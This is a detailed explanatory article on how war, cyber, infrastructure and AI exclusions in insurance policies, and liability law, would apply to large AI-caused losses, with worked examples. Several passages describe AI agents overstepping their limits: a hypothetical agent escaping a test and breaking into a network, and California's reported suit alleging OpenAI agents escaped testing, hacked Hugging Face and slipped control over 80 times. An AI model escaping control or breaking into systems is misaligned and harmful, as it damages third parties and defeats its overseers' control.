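The International Underwriting Association, which represents London insurers outside Lloyd's, published a wider clause that excludes loss "directly or indirectly caused by" the "use or operation of any Computer System". Read literally, this could exclude most losses in an automated factory. According to Hinshaw & Culbertson, the association's milder version only omits the reference to indirect causes. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA5528A Cyber and Data Total Exclusion Endorsement* (2025), written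 for Canadian liability policies, also excludes loss regardless of other causes.

### Failed infrastructure and widespread events

Type 5 war clauses have no impairment test. Cyber insurers often pair them with infrastructure exclusions, which remove cover for losses caused by the failure of outside services such as power grids. The Lloyd's Market Association lists versions of these exclusions by the brokers Marsh and WTW, the insurer AXA XL, and CyberAcuView, a company set up by cyber insurers. It notes that Marsh's version does not apply to "the failure of infrastructure under the control of the insured".

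Infrastructure exclusions generally depend on what failed, so the insurer does not have to prove who caused the failure. If AI agents at a power company spread the state's code and shut down the grid, the manufacturer could lose its cover for the days its factories stood idle, even if nobody identified the state. If the code damaged only the factories' own generators, Marsh's exclusion would not apply. Whether a cloud service or an AI model counts as infrastructure depends on each clause's definition.

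A widespread-event endorsement deals with attacks that hit many companies at once. Chubb introduced one in 2021 that can set a separate limit and deductible for these attacks and require the policyholder to bear a share of the loss. CyberAcuView's version can either exclude such attacks or cover them. When underwriters use it to grant cover, the Lloyd's Market Association encourages them to watch the limits they offer. A manufacturer with $50 million of ordinary cover might have only $5 million for a widespread event.

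These terms address accumulation more directly than a war exclusion does, because they can apply whether or not a state was involved. But they make a company's cover depend on what happened to other companies. The manufacturer might recover $5 million if the code reached hundreds of other firms and $50 million if it did not. It would have no good way of finding out how far the code had spread.

### AI exclusions

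AI exclusions depend on the part that AI played in a loss, so they can apply even if a state started it. The table shows the forms that Insurance Journal described and the wider exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced in 2025. Verisk is the parent company of the Insurance Services Office.

| Exclusion | Policies it is for | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI |
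| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability | The use or development of AI, failure to spot content that others made with AI, the company's AI policies, and breaches of legal duty in using AI |

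If the manufacturer's agent sent a customer infected files, and the customer's refrigeration plant then leaked ammonia and injured its workers, CG 40 47 could remove the manufacturer's cover for the workers' claims. The insurer would argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI because the agent passed on the code. The manufacturer would argue that they arose out of a state's attack and that the agent was only part of the background, like the war in the convoy case. Courts that read "arising out of" broadly would probably side with the insurer.

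A company might do better by arguing that a person's carelessness started the loss. In 2017 Washington's supreme court considered a pollution exclusion after a badly installed water heater leaked carbon monoxide into a home. The court held that the insurer should have defended the builder, because the careless installation was a covered cause and had set the leak in motion. The manufacturer could similarly argue that an employee carelessly gave the agent too much access. This might work in Washington, but it would be weaker in states without that rule.

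Berkley's wording leaves less room for dispute. It excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. If the manufacturer's shareholders sued its directors for leaving the agent unsupervised, their allegation alone might exclude the claim, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The insurer would have little need to prove AI's role, which is normally its main difficulty.

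An insurer needs only one exclusion to apply, so having several can help it even when it can't prove which one does. Suppose that a software company's professional liability policy has both a Berkley-style AI exclusion and an exclusion for every state cyberattack. A client's records are deleted, and the only realistic suspects are a foreign intelligence service and the company's own AI agent. If the policy had only one of these exclusions, the insurer would have to prove which suspect was responsible, but with both it could argue that the loss is excluded either way, as the Nord Stream insurers did with their list of suspects.

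### What insurers have filed

Researchers have tried to find out how many insurers exclude AI losses. RAND, an American research organization, published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson on 16 September 2026. As Hinton reports in *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), they read the policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators, along with AI incident databases, federal lawsuit records and state laws. They sorted insurers into three groups:

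- Some exclude AI losses, using the Verisk forms or their own.
- Some expressly cover them, including Munich Re, AXA XL and specialists such as Armilla and AIUC.
- The largest group has not taken a position, so its policies neither include nor exclude AI.

RAND concluded that silence leaves cover possible but makes disputes more likely. It identified the silent group by elimination and had no data on how many insurers had adopted the Verisk exclusions. Standard forms from Verisk's subsidiary appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, but each insurer chooses whether to add these exclusions. The filings also come only from the admitted market, where insurers must file their forms with regulators. Much specialist insurance, including most of what Lloyd's sells in the United States, falls outside that market.

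RAND's figures on harm suggest that neither lawsuits nor news reports are a good guide to insurance claims. Of 249 lawsuits about generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or model training, so most were aimed at developers. Of 713 publicly reported incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Runaway agents and AI-spread malware make up little of either count, although one such event could cause far larger losses than most of the recorded cases.

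*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026, revised June 2026) mapped the market in more detail by comparing 55 AI threats, including prompt injection, rogue agents and AI worms, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents, with AI models helping to find and check sources.

| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
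|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

The first row probably overstates how much the market covers. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they describe the result as an upper bound. Only six of the 26 products are ordinary types of policy, and 14 are special AI products, whose cover a company with only ordinary policies lacks. CSIS reproduces a table by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight ordinary lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That table seems to understate cover, given how many policies RAND found to be silent.

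Berkley's exclusion removed 39 of the 55 threats from coverage, and the exclusions for architects' and engineers' professional liability removed 33. The Verisk forms removed only three, because the researchers counted only threats that the published wording plainly described. They warn that a literal reading of "arising out of" would remove many more. No product covered the losses an insurer would suffer if a widely used AI model failed at many of the insurer's customers at once.

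### Why insurers want the exclusions, and what critics reply

Insurers say they cannot yet price AI losses. CSIS's examples range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed over its chatbot's wrong answer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Insurers worry most about one model failing at thousands of companies. Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions some underwriters "might just walk away from the risk".

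Brokers reply that AI is becoming too ordinary to separate from other causes. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, as saying that where AI is only a new form of an old risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" to a loss. Marsh earns its money from buyers of insurance, so it has a reason to want broad cover. But the food manufacturer's case supports his view, because its loss involved a state, a software supplier, an employee who set the agent's permissions and the agent itself. An AI exclusion would make coverage depend only on the agent's role.

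CSIS argues that insurers who exclude AI damage are giving up a chance to make AI safer. Insurers helped create fire and building codes by making cover depend on precautions, whereas an exclusion sets no conditions that a careful company could meet. CSIS also reports that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI damage. Approval does not oblige an insurer to use an exclusion, though, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

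Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing liability policies already cover AI silently, meaning without mentioning it, and they expect express AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did when it became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. AIUC, which sells AI insurance, considers silent cover a danger. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's finding that more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is in conventional policies and is largely unpriced.

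The danger of many losses at once is a good reason to cap what an insurer pays for a widespread event, but a much weaker reason to exclude one company's AI mistake, which is the kind of loss insurers have long pooled. Fenwick warns that some insurers are narrowing their cover less visibly, through revised definitions, application questions and restrictive exceptions, so a policy may no longer cover an AI loss even if it has no exclusion with "AI" in its title.

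## One large loss worked through a company's policies

A large company usually holds several policies with different exclusions, so the unpaid part of a loss is what remains after subtracting what each insurer owes. The example here is invented and ignores deductibles.

An AI system breaks into the network of a manufacturer in New Jersey and shuts down its computers, all of which are in the United States. The company loses $250 million from the computer failure itself. With the controls dead, an oven overheats and starts a fire that does $50 million of damage. Customers who relied on the company's work claim another $100 million, and the company is liable for all of it. The total is $400 million. The company has three policies:

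- The cyber policy covers the company's own losses from computer failure, whatever the cause, up to $150 million. It contains LMA5567A, the most widely used Lloyd's market exclusion for war and state cyberattacks.
- The property policy covers physical damage up to $500 million. It excludes losses from cyber incidents but pays for a resulting fire, and it has the "hostile or warlike action" exclusion from Merck's policies.
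- The professional liability policy covers customers' claims up to $50 million. It excludes any claim involving AI, whoever used the AI.

The limits add up to $700 million, so the company seems to have more than enough insurance. Most of these terms are ordinary. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* estimates that large American companies buy an average of about $120 million in cyber limits. Trischan (2024) explains that since 2020 the Insurance Services Office has required one of two cyber exclusions on commercial property policies that use its forms. Under the stricter one, the policy covers only a resulting fire or explosion and very small amounts of lost data and income. According to Gen Re's *ISO's Cyber Incident Exclusion Endorsements*, insurers pay for such a fire up to the policy's full limit. The AI exclusion is the least typical term, since most insurers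 have not taken a position on AI.

### What each insurer would pay

Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system did the damage, and the only dispute is who was behind it. The table gives the payments, in millions of dollars, under four findings.

| Finding | Cyber insurer | Property insurer | Professional liability insurer | Total paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals ran the AI system | 150 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
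| A state ran it in peacetime, and the United States became an impacted state | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 350 |
| A private company's AI agent acted without instruction | 150 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| The same, but the cyber policy requires a malicious act | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 350 |
| Nobody can tell | 150, late | 50 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

If criminals were responsible, LMA5567A does not apply and the cyber insurer pays its full limit. The company bears the other $100 million of its computer losses. The professional liability insurer pays nothing because the criminals used AI, though it would have owed $50 million if they had done the same damage with code written by hand. As more attackers use AI, an exclusion this wide could remove cover for customers' claims after almost any break-in.

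Even so, the AI exclusion accounts for only $50 million of the $200 million that goes unpaid. The other $150 million is above the policies' limits. Swiss Re found that about ten cyber losses a year over the past five years exceeded the $120 million average, and suggests that some large companies may need to double their limits.

### If a state was responsible

The manufacturer's loss alone would not make the United States an impacted state, so the finding against a state assumes that the same operation also did great damage to essential services, such as hospitals and banks. LMA5567A then removes the cover for the manufacturer's computers. If the state had attacked only the manufacturer and caused it the same damage, the cyber insurer would have owed $150 million. The company therefore loses that money because of the damage to other organizations.

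The property insurer still owes $50 million under the Merck ruling, in which the court interpreted "hostile or warlike action" as requiring military action. This is the least certain figure in the table, because an operation that crippled a country's hospitals and payment systems would look more like the pursuit of a military objective than NotPetya did. If a court took that view, the company would recover nothing.

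The $50 million also depends on the loss being a fire. In an attack on a German steel mill that came to light in 2014, intruders left operators unable to shut down a blast furnace properly, which caused massive damage. The standard American form would pay only for the part of such damage caused by fire or explosion. London clauses vary more, as BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020) explains. Two clauses in use since 2001 excluded losses from a computer virus but paid for a resulting fire, even if somebody had introduced the virus deliberately. The newer LMA5400 pays for a fire only if the cause was accidental. BMS, a broker that sells cover to fill this gap, warned that companies might be "completely uninsured" for large fires caused by a cyberattack. With LMA5400 in its property policy, the manufacturer would receive $150 million if criminals were responsible and nothing if a state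 was.

### If an AI agent acted on its own

Suppose instead that another company was testing an AI agent, and the agent escaped and broke into the manufacturer's network without being told to. No state directed it, so no exclusion applies and the cyber insurer pays $150 million. The result changes if the policy covers only malicious acts, as Merck's cover for computer failures without physical damage did. The manufacturer would have to prove malice, and a court might well find none in software that was trying to finish a test. The manufacturer would then recover only the $50 million for the fire, as it would after a grave attack by a state.

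Morgan Lewis advises policyholders to check whether their cover depends on an external attacker, malicious intent or unauthorized credentials. The escaped agent came from outside and had no permission to enter, so only malicious intent is in doubt. If the manufacturer's own agent had shut down the computers with valid credentials, a policy with any of the three conditions might not pay.

The property policy might be more useful in that case. The standard form defines a cyber incident as unauthorized access, harmful code or a denial-of-service attack, and an agent acting within its permissions may have done none of these. The exclusion would not apply, and the fire would be insured like any other. If the policy also had Merck's broad definition of damage, which included corrupted data, the manufacturer could try to claim at least some of the $100 million above its cyber limit from the property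 insurer. An ordinary property policy would probably not support that claim, because courts have disagreed about whether a computer failure is physical damage.

### If nobody can tell

The cyber insurer has to prove that a state was responsible. If the evidence is inconclusive, it owes the same $150 million it would owe after a criminal attack. Inconclusive evidence may be common. Joani Green of the security firm S-RM, quoted in Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026), warned that "traditional logs may not be enough to understand what happened" when an AI system was involved.

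Delay reduces the value of the payment. Merck told its insurers about its loss in July 2017. They first raised the war exclusion in March 2018, and most of them refused the claim that August, nearly 14 months after the attack, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. If the manufacturer waited six and a half years for its $150 million, as Merck did for its final settlement, and borrowed at 8 percent a year while earning simple interest at 4 percent, it would be about $58 million short, which is more than the AI exclusion cost it.

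Many such disputes would settle. If both sides think the insurer has a one in three chance of proving that a state was responsible and that the United States was impacted, the claim is worth about $100 million before legal costs. The manufacturer might accept that, which would bring its total to $150 million.

The figures also apply only if the sole doubt is who was behind the AI system. If the logs left it unclear whether AI was involved, the professional liability insurer could not prove that its exclusion applied and would owe $50 million, bringing the total to $250 million. But if the cyber policy covers only malicious acts and an escaped agent could realistically have caused the loss, the manufacturer must prove that the act was malicious and may lose the $150 million.

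### Changing one term at a time

The next table shows what the three insurers would pay in total, in millions of dollars, if only one term or fact changed. The cyber policy covers any computer failure, malicious or not.

| Change | Criminals | State | Private AI agent | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| No AI exclusion | 250 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| LMA5564A instead of LMA5567A | 200 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
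| Cyber limit of $300 million | 300 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Cyber policy pays at most a tenth of its limit for AI losses | 65 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| State attack was part of a war | – | 0 | – | – |

Removing the AI exclusion adds $50 million under every finding if the professional liability policy has no applicable war exclusion. Customers' claims would still exceed that policy's limit by $50 million.

LMA5564A, which excludes every state cyber operation, gives the same result as LMA5567A in the example because the attack was grave enough for both clauses to apply. If the attack had not made the United States an impacted state, the company would recover $200 million under LMA5567A and $50 million under LMA5564A. The clauses also differ if some of the computers are abroad. Suppose $100 million of the computer losses had happened at a plant in Mexico, and Mexico was not an impacted state. If the cyber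 insurer proved that a state was responsible, it would still pay that $100 million under LMA5567A but would pay nothing under LMA5564A.

A larger cyber limit would add $100 million to the manufacturer's recovery under every finding except the one against a state. Under that finding, the manufacturer would still recover only $50 million even if it bought twice as much insurance.

A low cap on AI losses would reduce the manufacturer's cyber payment almost as much as the state exclusion does. Salangsang warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might find only $500,000 of it available for an AI claim. A cap in the same proportion would cut the manufacturer's payment from $150 million to $15 million under every finding except the one against a state, even though its policy expressly covers AI. Under the finding against a state, the cap makes no difference because the cyber insurer already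 owes nothing.

A finding that the attack was part of a war would probably reduce the total to zero. The cyber insurer would owe nothing even for computers in Mexico, because the exception for computers abroad does not apply in war. The property insurer would also have a much better case than Merck's insurers had.

The manufacturer could still cite the wording of its fire cover. In the farm property form that PropertyCasualty360 reproduces, the insurer promises that if a cyber incident results in fire, "we will pay for the loss or damage". Read alone, that promise has no exception for war, but it is an exception to the cyber exclusion, and an exception to one exclusion does not normally cancel another. The manufacturer has a better chance if the two disputes go to different courts and the second is not convinced that the attack was warlike.

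### A thousand companies at once

Suppose the same AI system causes the same loss at 1,000 companies with identical policies. The damage would total $400 billion, about forty times the estimate for NotPetya, so this is an extreme case. If criminals or a private agent were responsible, or if nobody could tell who was, cyber insurers would owe $150 billion and property insurers $50 billion. If a state was responsible and the United States was an impacted state, cyber insurers would owe nothing.

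Cyber insurers could not easily pay $150 billion, which is more than nine times the $16.4 billion in premiums that Swiss Re expects worldwide in 2026. American premiums were about $9.46 billion in 2025, and ordinary claims took 53 percent of them, according to Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). At that rate, American insurers would need more than thirty years to collect $150 billion after paying ordinary claims, even if they had no other expenses. Some insurers would probably fail, and their customers would receive less than the table suggests.

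A study by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics reached a similar conclusion without using these figures. Hinton's *Swiss Re* (2026) reports the study's view that extreme accumulations of cyber losses "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity". The study also notes that three companies controlled 70 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, so one failure could lead to claims from otherwise unrelated customers.

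The impacted state test works fairly well for insurers in this case. An operation that disables 1,000 large companies is much more likely to do major harm to the country than one that disables a single factory, so the exclusion tends to apply when the claims are largest. But if 400 of the companies had their computers in countries that were not impacted, cyber insurers would still owe $60 billion even after proving that a state was responsible.

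The test does not help insurers if no state was involved. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that reliance on a few AI developers could cause losses at many companies at once. If 1,000 manufacturers ran their plants with the same model and it failed in all of them, cyber insurers would owe the full $150 billion. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events. These would protect insurers whoever was responsible, but would leave each manufacturer with the same $50 million that it recovers after a grave state attack.

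With $150 billion at stake, cyber insurers would spend far more on proving that a state was responsible than any of them would over one factory. Property insurers would have a reason to challenge the Merck ruling, since they would still owe $50 billion for the fires. But American procedure could work against the insurers. If an insurer wins on attribution, companies that took no part in that lawsuit can generally still argue the question in their own cases, but if it loses, many courts can stop it from arguing the question again. An insurer with 100 of these customers might therefore have to win 100 times, and one clear defeat could decide attribution against it in the remaining cases.

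## Who is liable when insurers do not pay

An exclusion frees the insurer from paying, but it does not change the liability of whoever caused the loss. Suppose a state ran the AI system that attacked the New Jersey manufacturer, and insurers paid only $50 million of its $400 million loss. To recover the other $350 million, the manufacturer could still sue the state, the developer of the AI model, or another company that deployed the model carelessly. Its chances of winning, like its insurance claim, would depend partly on who was behind the attack.

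### Suing the attacker

Victims seldom recover anything from criminal hackers, who are hard to identify and often live in countries that will not extradite them. A foreign state is easier to find and has money, but sovereign immunity usually protects it, because one country's courts do not hear claims against another unless an exception applies.

In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 lists the exceptions to foreign states' immunity from lawsuits. One allows claims over injury or property damage in the country, but courts have read it to require that the whole wrong happen there. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by an American in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer and recorded his internet calls. The court held that the exception did not apply because Ethiopia had allegedly planned the operation and sent the spyware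 from abroad. By that reasoning, almost any state that hacks from its own territory is immune.

A 2016 law lets victims of terrorism in the United States sue a foreign state even if it acted from abroad. Terrorism has to involve violence or danger to human life, so an attack that disabled hospital ventilators might qualify, but one that erased a factory's records would not. The law also excludes acts of war. To sue, a company would have to prove the state's role, even if it had told its insurer that nobody could.

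English judges have at times read the exceptions to state immunity more broadly. In 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed two dissidents living in Britain to sue Bahrain over spyware it had allegedly put on their laptops from abroad. But the English exception covers only personal injury and damage to physical property, so it would not cover most of what a company loses in a cyberattack. Even a claimant who wins may be unable to collect, because most state property is immune from seizure.

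Americans harmed by an AI system that their own federal government ran can sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment or over combat activities in wartime. A company harmed by an AI agent that escaped from a government test would probably have to show that a government employee broke a specific safety rule.

### Suing the company that built or used the AI

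Companies cannot easily avoid liability by blaming the software. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

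The victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. A deployer might be negligent if it gave an agent access to its customers' systems and did not monitor it. A developer might be negligent if it released a model knowing that its safeguards were easy to defeat.

Courts also limit the kinds of loss that a negligent company has to pay for. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected negligence claims against a gas company by local businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents away. The court's reason was that the leak had not injured the businesses or damaged their property. Similarly, if an AI system disabled a payment network, the network's owner might have a claim for its damaged systems, but shops that only lost sales might not.

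Customers of the developer or deployer face another obstacle, because contracts usually cap what a supplier owes. Delta Air Lines says that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost it more than $500 million in 2024. CrowdStrike says the contract limits its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, to which the cap may not apply. The cap does not bind people who never signed the contract, so a developer may owe more to them than to its own customers.

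### When somebody else's crime comes between

A developer will often reply that the attacker caused the loss. Lawyers call a later act a superseding cause if it breaks the link between negligence and harm. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a derailed tank car had spilled gasoline into a street, and a man struck a match. The court held that the railroad was liable for the explosion if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to cause it.

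Modern courts are less forgiving of a defendant whose carelessness gave a criminal the opportunity. California's standard jury instructions require the defendant to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of act.

Courts have applied this idea to terrorism with different results. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the company they believed had made the fertilizer in the bomb, arguing that it should have made a product that could not explode. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1998, holding that the company could not have foreseen the crime. But in 2003 a federal judge let families of people killed on September 11 sue Boeing over its cockpit doors, holding that Boeing could have foreseen that hijackers who got into a cockpit might crash the plane.

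An AI model resembles the fertilizer in some ways, since most people use it for harmless purposes. Its safeguards are more like the cockpit door, because developers add them to prevent the kind of misuse a victim would sue over. If an attacker got past safeguards that a careful developer would have strengthened, it is hard to call the attack unforeseeable. Developers also describe the danger in their own documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that malicious actors might get around its safeguards. Such a warning makes it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack, though it does not show that the developer was careless.

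Proof that a state was behind the attack should make little difference to foreseeability, since the jury instruction concerns the type of act and not who committed it. It matters more to whether the attack would have happened without the model. A gang with no skilled programmers may have needed the model to attack. An intelligence service could probably have written its own malicious code or used another developer's model. The victim could answer that AI let the service reach far more targets, but the victim would have to show that it would not otherwise have been attacked.

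Some U.S. states also divide responsibility among everyone at fault, including parties that cannot be sued. If a Texas jury found a foreign state 60 percent responsible for the manufacturer's unpaid $350 million and a negligent developer 40 percent responsible, the developer would owe $140 million. The manufacturer would bear the other $210 million because the foreign state is immune. In California, the developer would owe the whole $350 million because each defendant is liable for all of the victim's economic loss.

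### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over incidents that include its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices. It also alleges that the company is a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct unreasonably interferes with the rights or safety of the community.

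The state's case depends heavily on foreseeability. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The complaint alleges that:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while it trained and experimented with its models;
- it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from;
- it ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had got out;
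- its officials told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

If the state can prove the last two allegations, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. No criminal or government came between the company's test and the damage, so OpenAI cannot blame anyone else's crime. An English ruling from 1970 suggests that treating the agents as independent wrongdoers would not help the company much. Seven young offenders had escaped from an island at night while the officers in charge of them slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable, because an escape by boat was just what the officers should have guarded against.

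OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Sharing the problem with other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as they did, but it also suggests that the risk was well known.

The public nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to selling a lawful product. California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017 an appeal court there upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint. Bonta's case is also closer to a traditional nuisance, because it concerns what OpenAI did in its own tests more than what it sold.

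The suit would do little for companies in the manufacturer's position because it does not seek ordinary compensation for damage. Smalley reports that California wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organizations lost. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A finding that the attack was foreseeable could still encourage private claims. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported.

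If OpenAI loses in court, its insurers might well refuse to pay. California's supreme court held in 1992 that liability policies do not cover money that a company has to give back under the Unfair Competition Law. State law also forbids insurers to cover a policyholder's willful wrongdoing. In 2022 an appeal court applied that rule to one of the lead paint companies because its predecessor had promoted the paint for homes knowing it was harmful. The California Attorney General's office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" testing models without adequate safeguards. Stronger proof that OpenAI knew of the danger would therefore weaken its insurance claim.

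A suit that Florida filed in June raises the issue of intervening crime more directly. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state is suing OpenAI for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims. It alleges that the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025 had used ChatGPT. It also wants the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. A ruling on the shooting could show whether a developer is liable when a user commits a crime that its model allegedly helped with.

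### When the insurer has paid

An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the policyholder's right to sue whoever was responsible, which lawyers call subrogation. The insurer therefore gains by showing that a developer or deployer was at fault. It gets no better rights than the policyholder had, so if the policyholder's contract with a developer limits claims to a year's fees, the same limit applies to the insurer.

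When a defendant cannot pay everyone, the order of payment depends on the jurisdiction. Suppose a company loses $100 million, its insurer pays $60 million, and the developer can pay only $50 million. Under the "made whole" rule that many American states apply, the company takes the first $40 million and the insurer gets the remaining $10 million. English law gives the same result if the unpaid $40 million was above the policy's limit. If the $40 million was a deductible, the insurer takes the whole $50 million. Policies can change either rule.

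An insurer that blames a foreign state for an attack can also weaken its later case against the developer. It might refuse a claim on that ground, lose the dispute, pay, and then sue the developer. The developer would quote the insurer's earlier argument and say that a state with its own hackers did not need the developer's model. Courts do not generally hold a party to an argument that failed, but a jury might doubt an insurer that has changed its position.

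### Losing cover for liability

A finding that a state was responsible for an attack can hurt a developer as well as help it. The Lloyd's market clause LMA5567A excludes both the policyholder's own losses and its liability to others. If a developer's liability policy contains the clause, and the attack was part of a war or did major harm to a country, the developer may have to pay any judgment itself.

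Suppose the developer was negligent, is liable for the manufacturer's entire $400 million loss and has $300 million of liability insurance. It owes the money partly to the manufacturer and partly to the insurers that have already paid the manufacturer. If criminals carried out the attack, the developer's insurer pays $300 million and the developer pays the remaining $100 million. If a state carried it out and the United States became an impacted state, the developer's insurer pays nothing and the developer has to pay the whole $400 million.

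The clause's exception for computers abroad applies only to computers that the policyholder or its service providers use, so it does not help the developer much. If the manufacturer or its insurer sued the developer over damaged computers in Mexico, the exception would not restore the developer's cover.

This gives the developer and its insurer different reasons to investigate. Both want the court to find that a state's attack caused the loss, not the developer's carelessness. But evidence of the state's role could leave the developer uninsured if the court finds it liable anyway, so a cautious developer might decide not to blame a state. An insurer that controlled the defense could collect that evidence against its customer's interests. Under California law, when a coverage dispute creates such a conflict, the policyholder can generally choose its own lawyer and have the insurer pay.

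### Supplying an army

Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, shows how a war exclusion can remove a manufacturer's liability cover years after the war. Veterans sued the makers over illnesses they blamed on it, and in 1984 seven companies settled for $180 million. One of them, Diamond Shamrock, claimed on its insurance. In 1992 a New Jersey appeals court held that the war exclusion in some of its policies applied. The company had made the herbicide in Newark and taken no part in the fighting, but it owed the money to soldiers who had been exposed to its product in a war.

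The ruling would probably apply to an AI developer whose targeting system misidentified a vehicle in combat and killed allied soldiers. The developer's connection with war would be closer than that of Diamond Shamrock, whose herbicide allegedly caused illness long after the fighting. LMA5567A would lead to the same result, because it excludes loss arising "directly or indirectly" from a war and does not require the policyholder to be fighting in it.

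The ruling would be much harder to apply to an army's peacetime use of AI. If the same developer's software leaked soldiers' medical records from a base in Texas, the loss would have nothing to do with fighting, even though the customer was an army. A military contract also should not affect cover for a civilian customer who uses the same model. An intermediate case is an army's wartime logistics system that sends a truck with bad brakes onto a public road at home. An insurer would argue that the war had increased the traffic, and the developer would argue that the brakes would have failed in peacetime too.

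American developers may also have a defense that reduces their need for insurance. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In 2008 a federal appeals court relied on this defense to reject later claims against the makers of Agent Orange. The defense suits a chemical with a fixed formula better than an AI model, whose behavior nobody can specify precisely. A developer that sold the military its ordinary commercial model would struggle to show that the government had approved the feature that went wrong.

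### War as a defense in nuclear and pollution law

Some laws make companies pay for disasters without proof of negligence, and many of them make an exception for war. Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, excuses a company if an act of war was the only cause of the pollution. Under international conventions, the owner of an oil tanker is not liable for a spill that results from war or insurrection. The American compensation scheme for nuclear accidents does not cover claims arising from an act of war. British law excuses a nuclear operator if the damage came from hostile action in an armed conflict.

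Courts have interpreted "war" differently in these laws than in insurance. In 2014 a property developer asked the Second Circuit to hold the owners of the World Trade Center, among others, liable for the cost of removing dust that the September 11 attacks had left in a nearby building. The court held that the attacks were an act of war under Superfund, although no government had carried them out. In the Pan Am hijacking case, the same court had required at least a de facto government for a war, but there it was interpreting an insurance exclusion, which it read against the insurers who relied on it.

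Working for an army does not by itself give a company the act-of-war defense. During the Second World War, oil companies in California dumped acid waste from making aviation fuel for the government. In 2002 another federal appeals court held that the dumping was not an act of war, because the companies had chosen how to dispose of the waste and no enemy had made them dump it.

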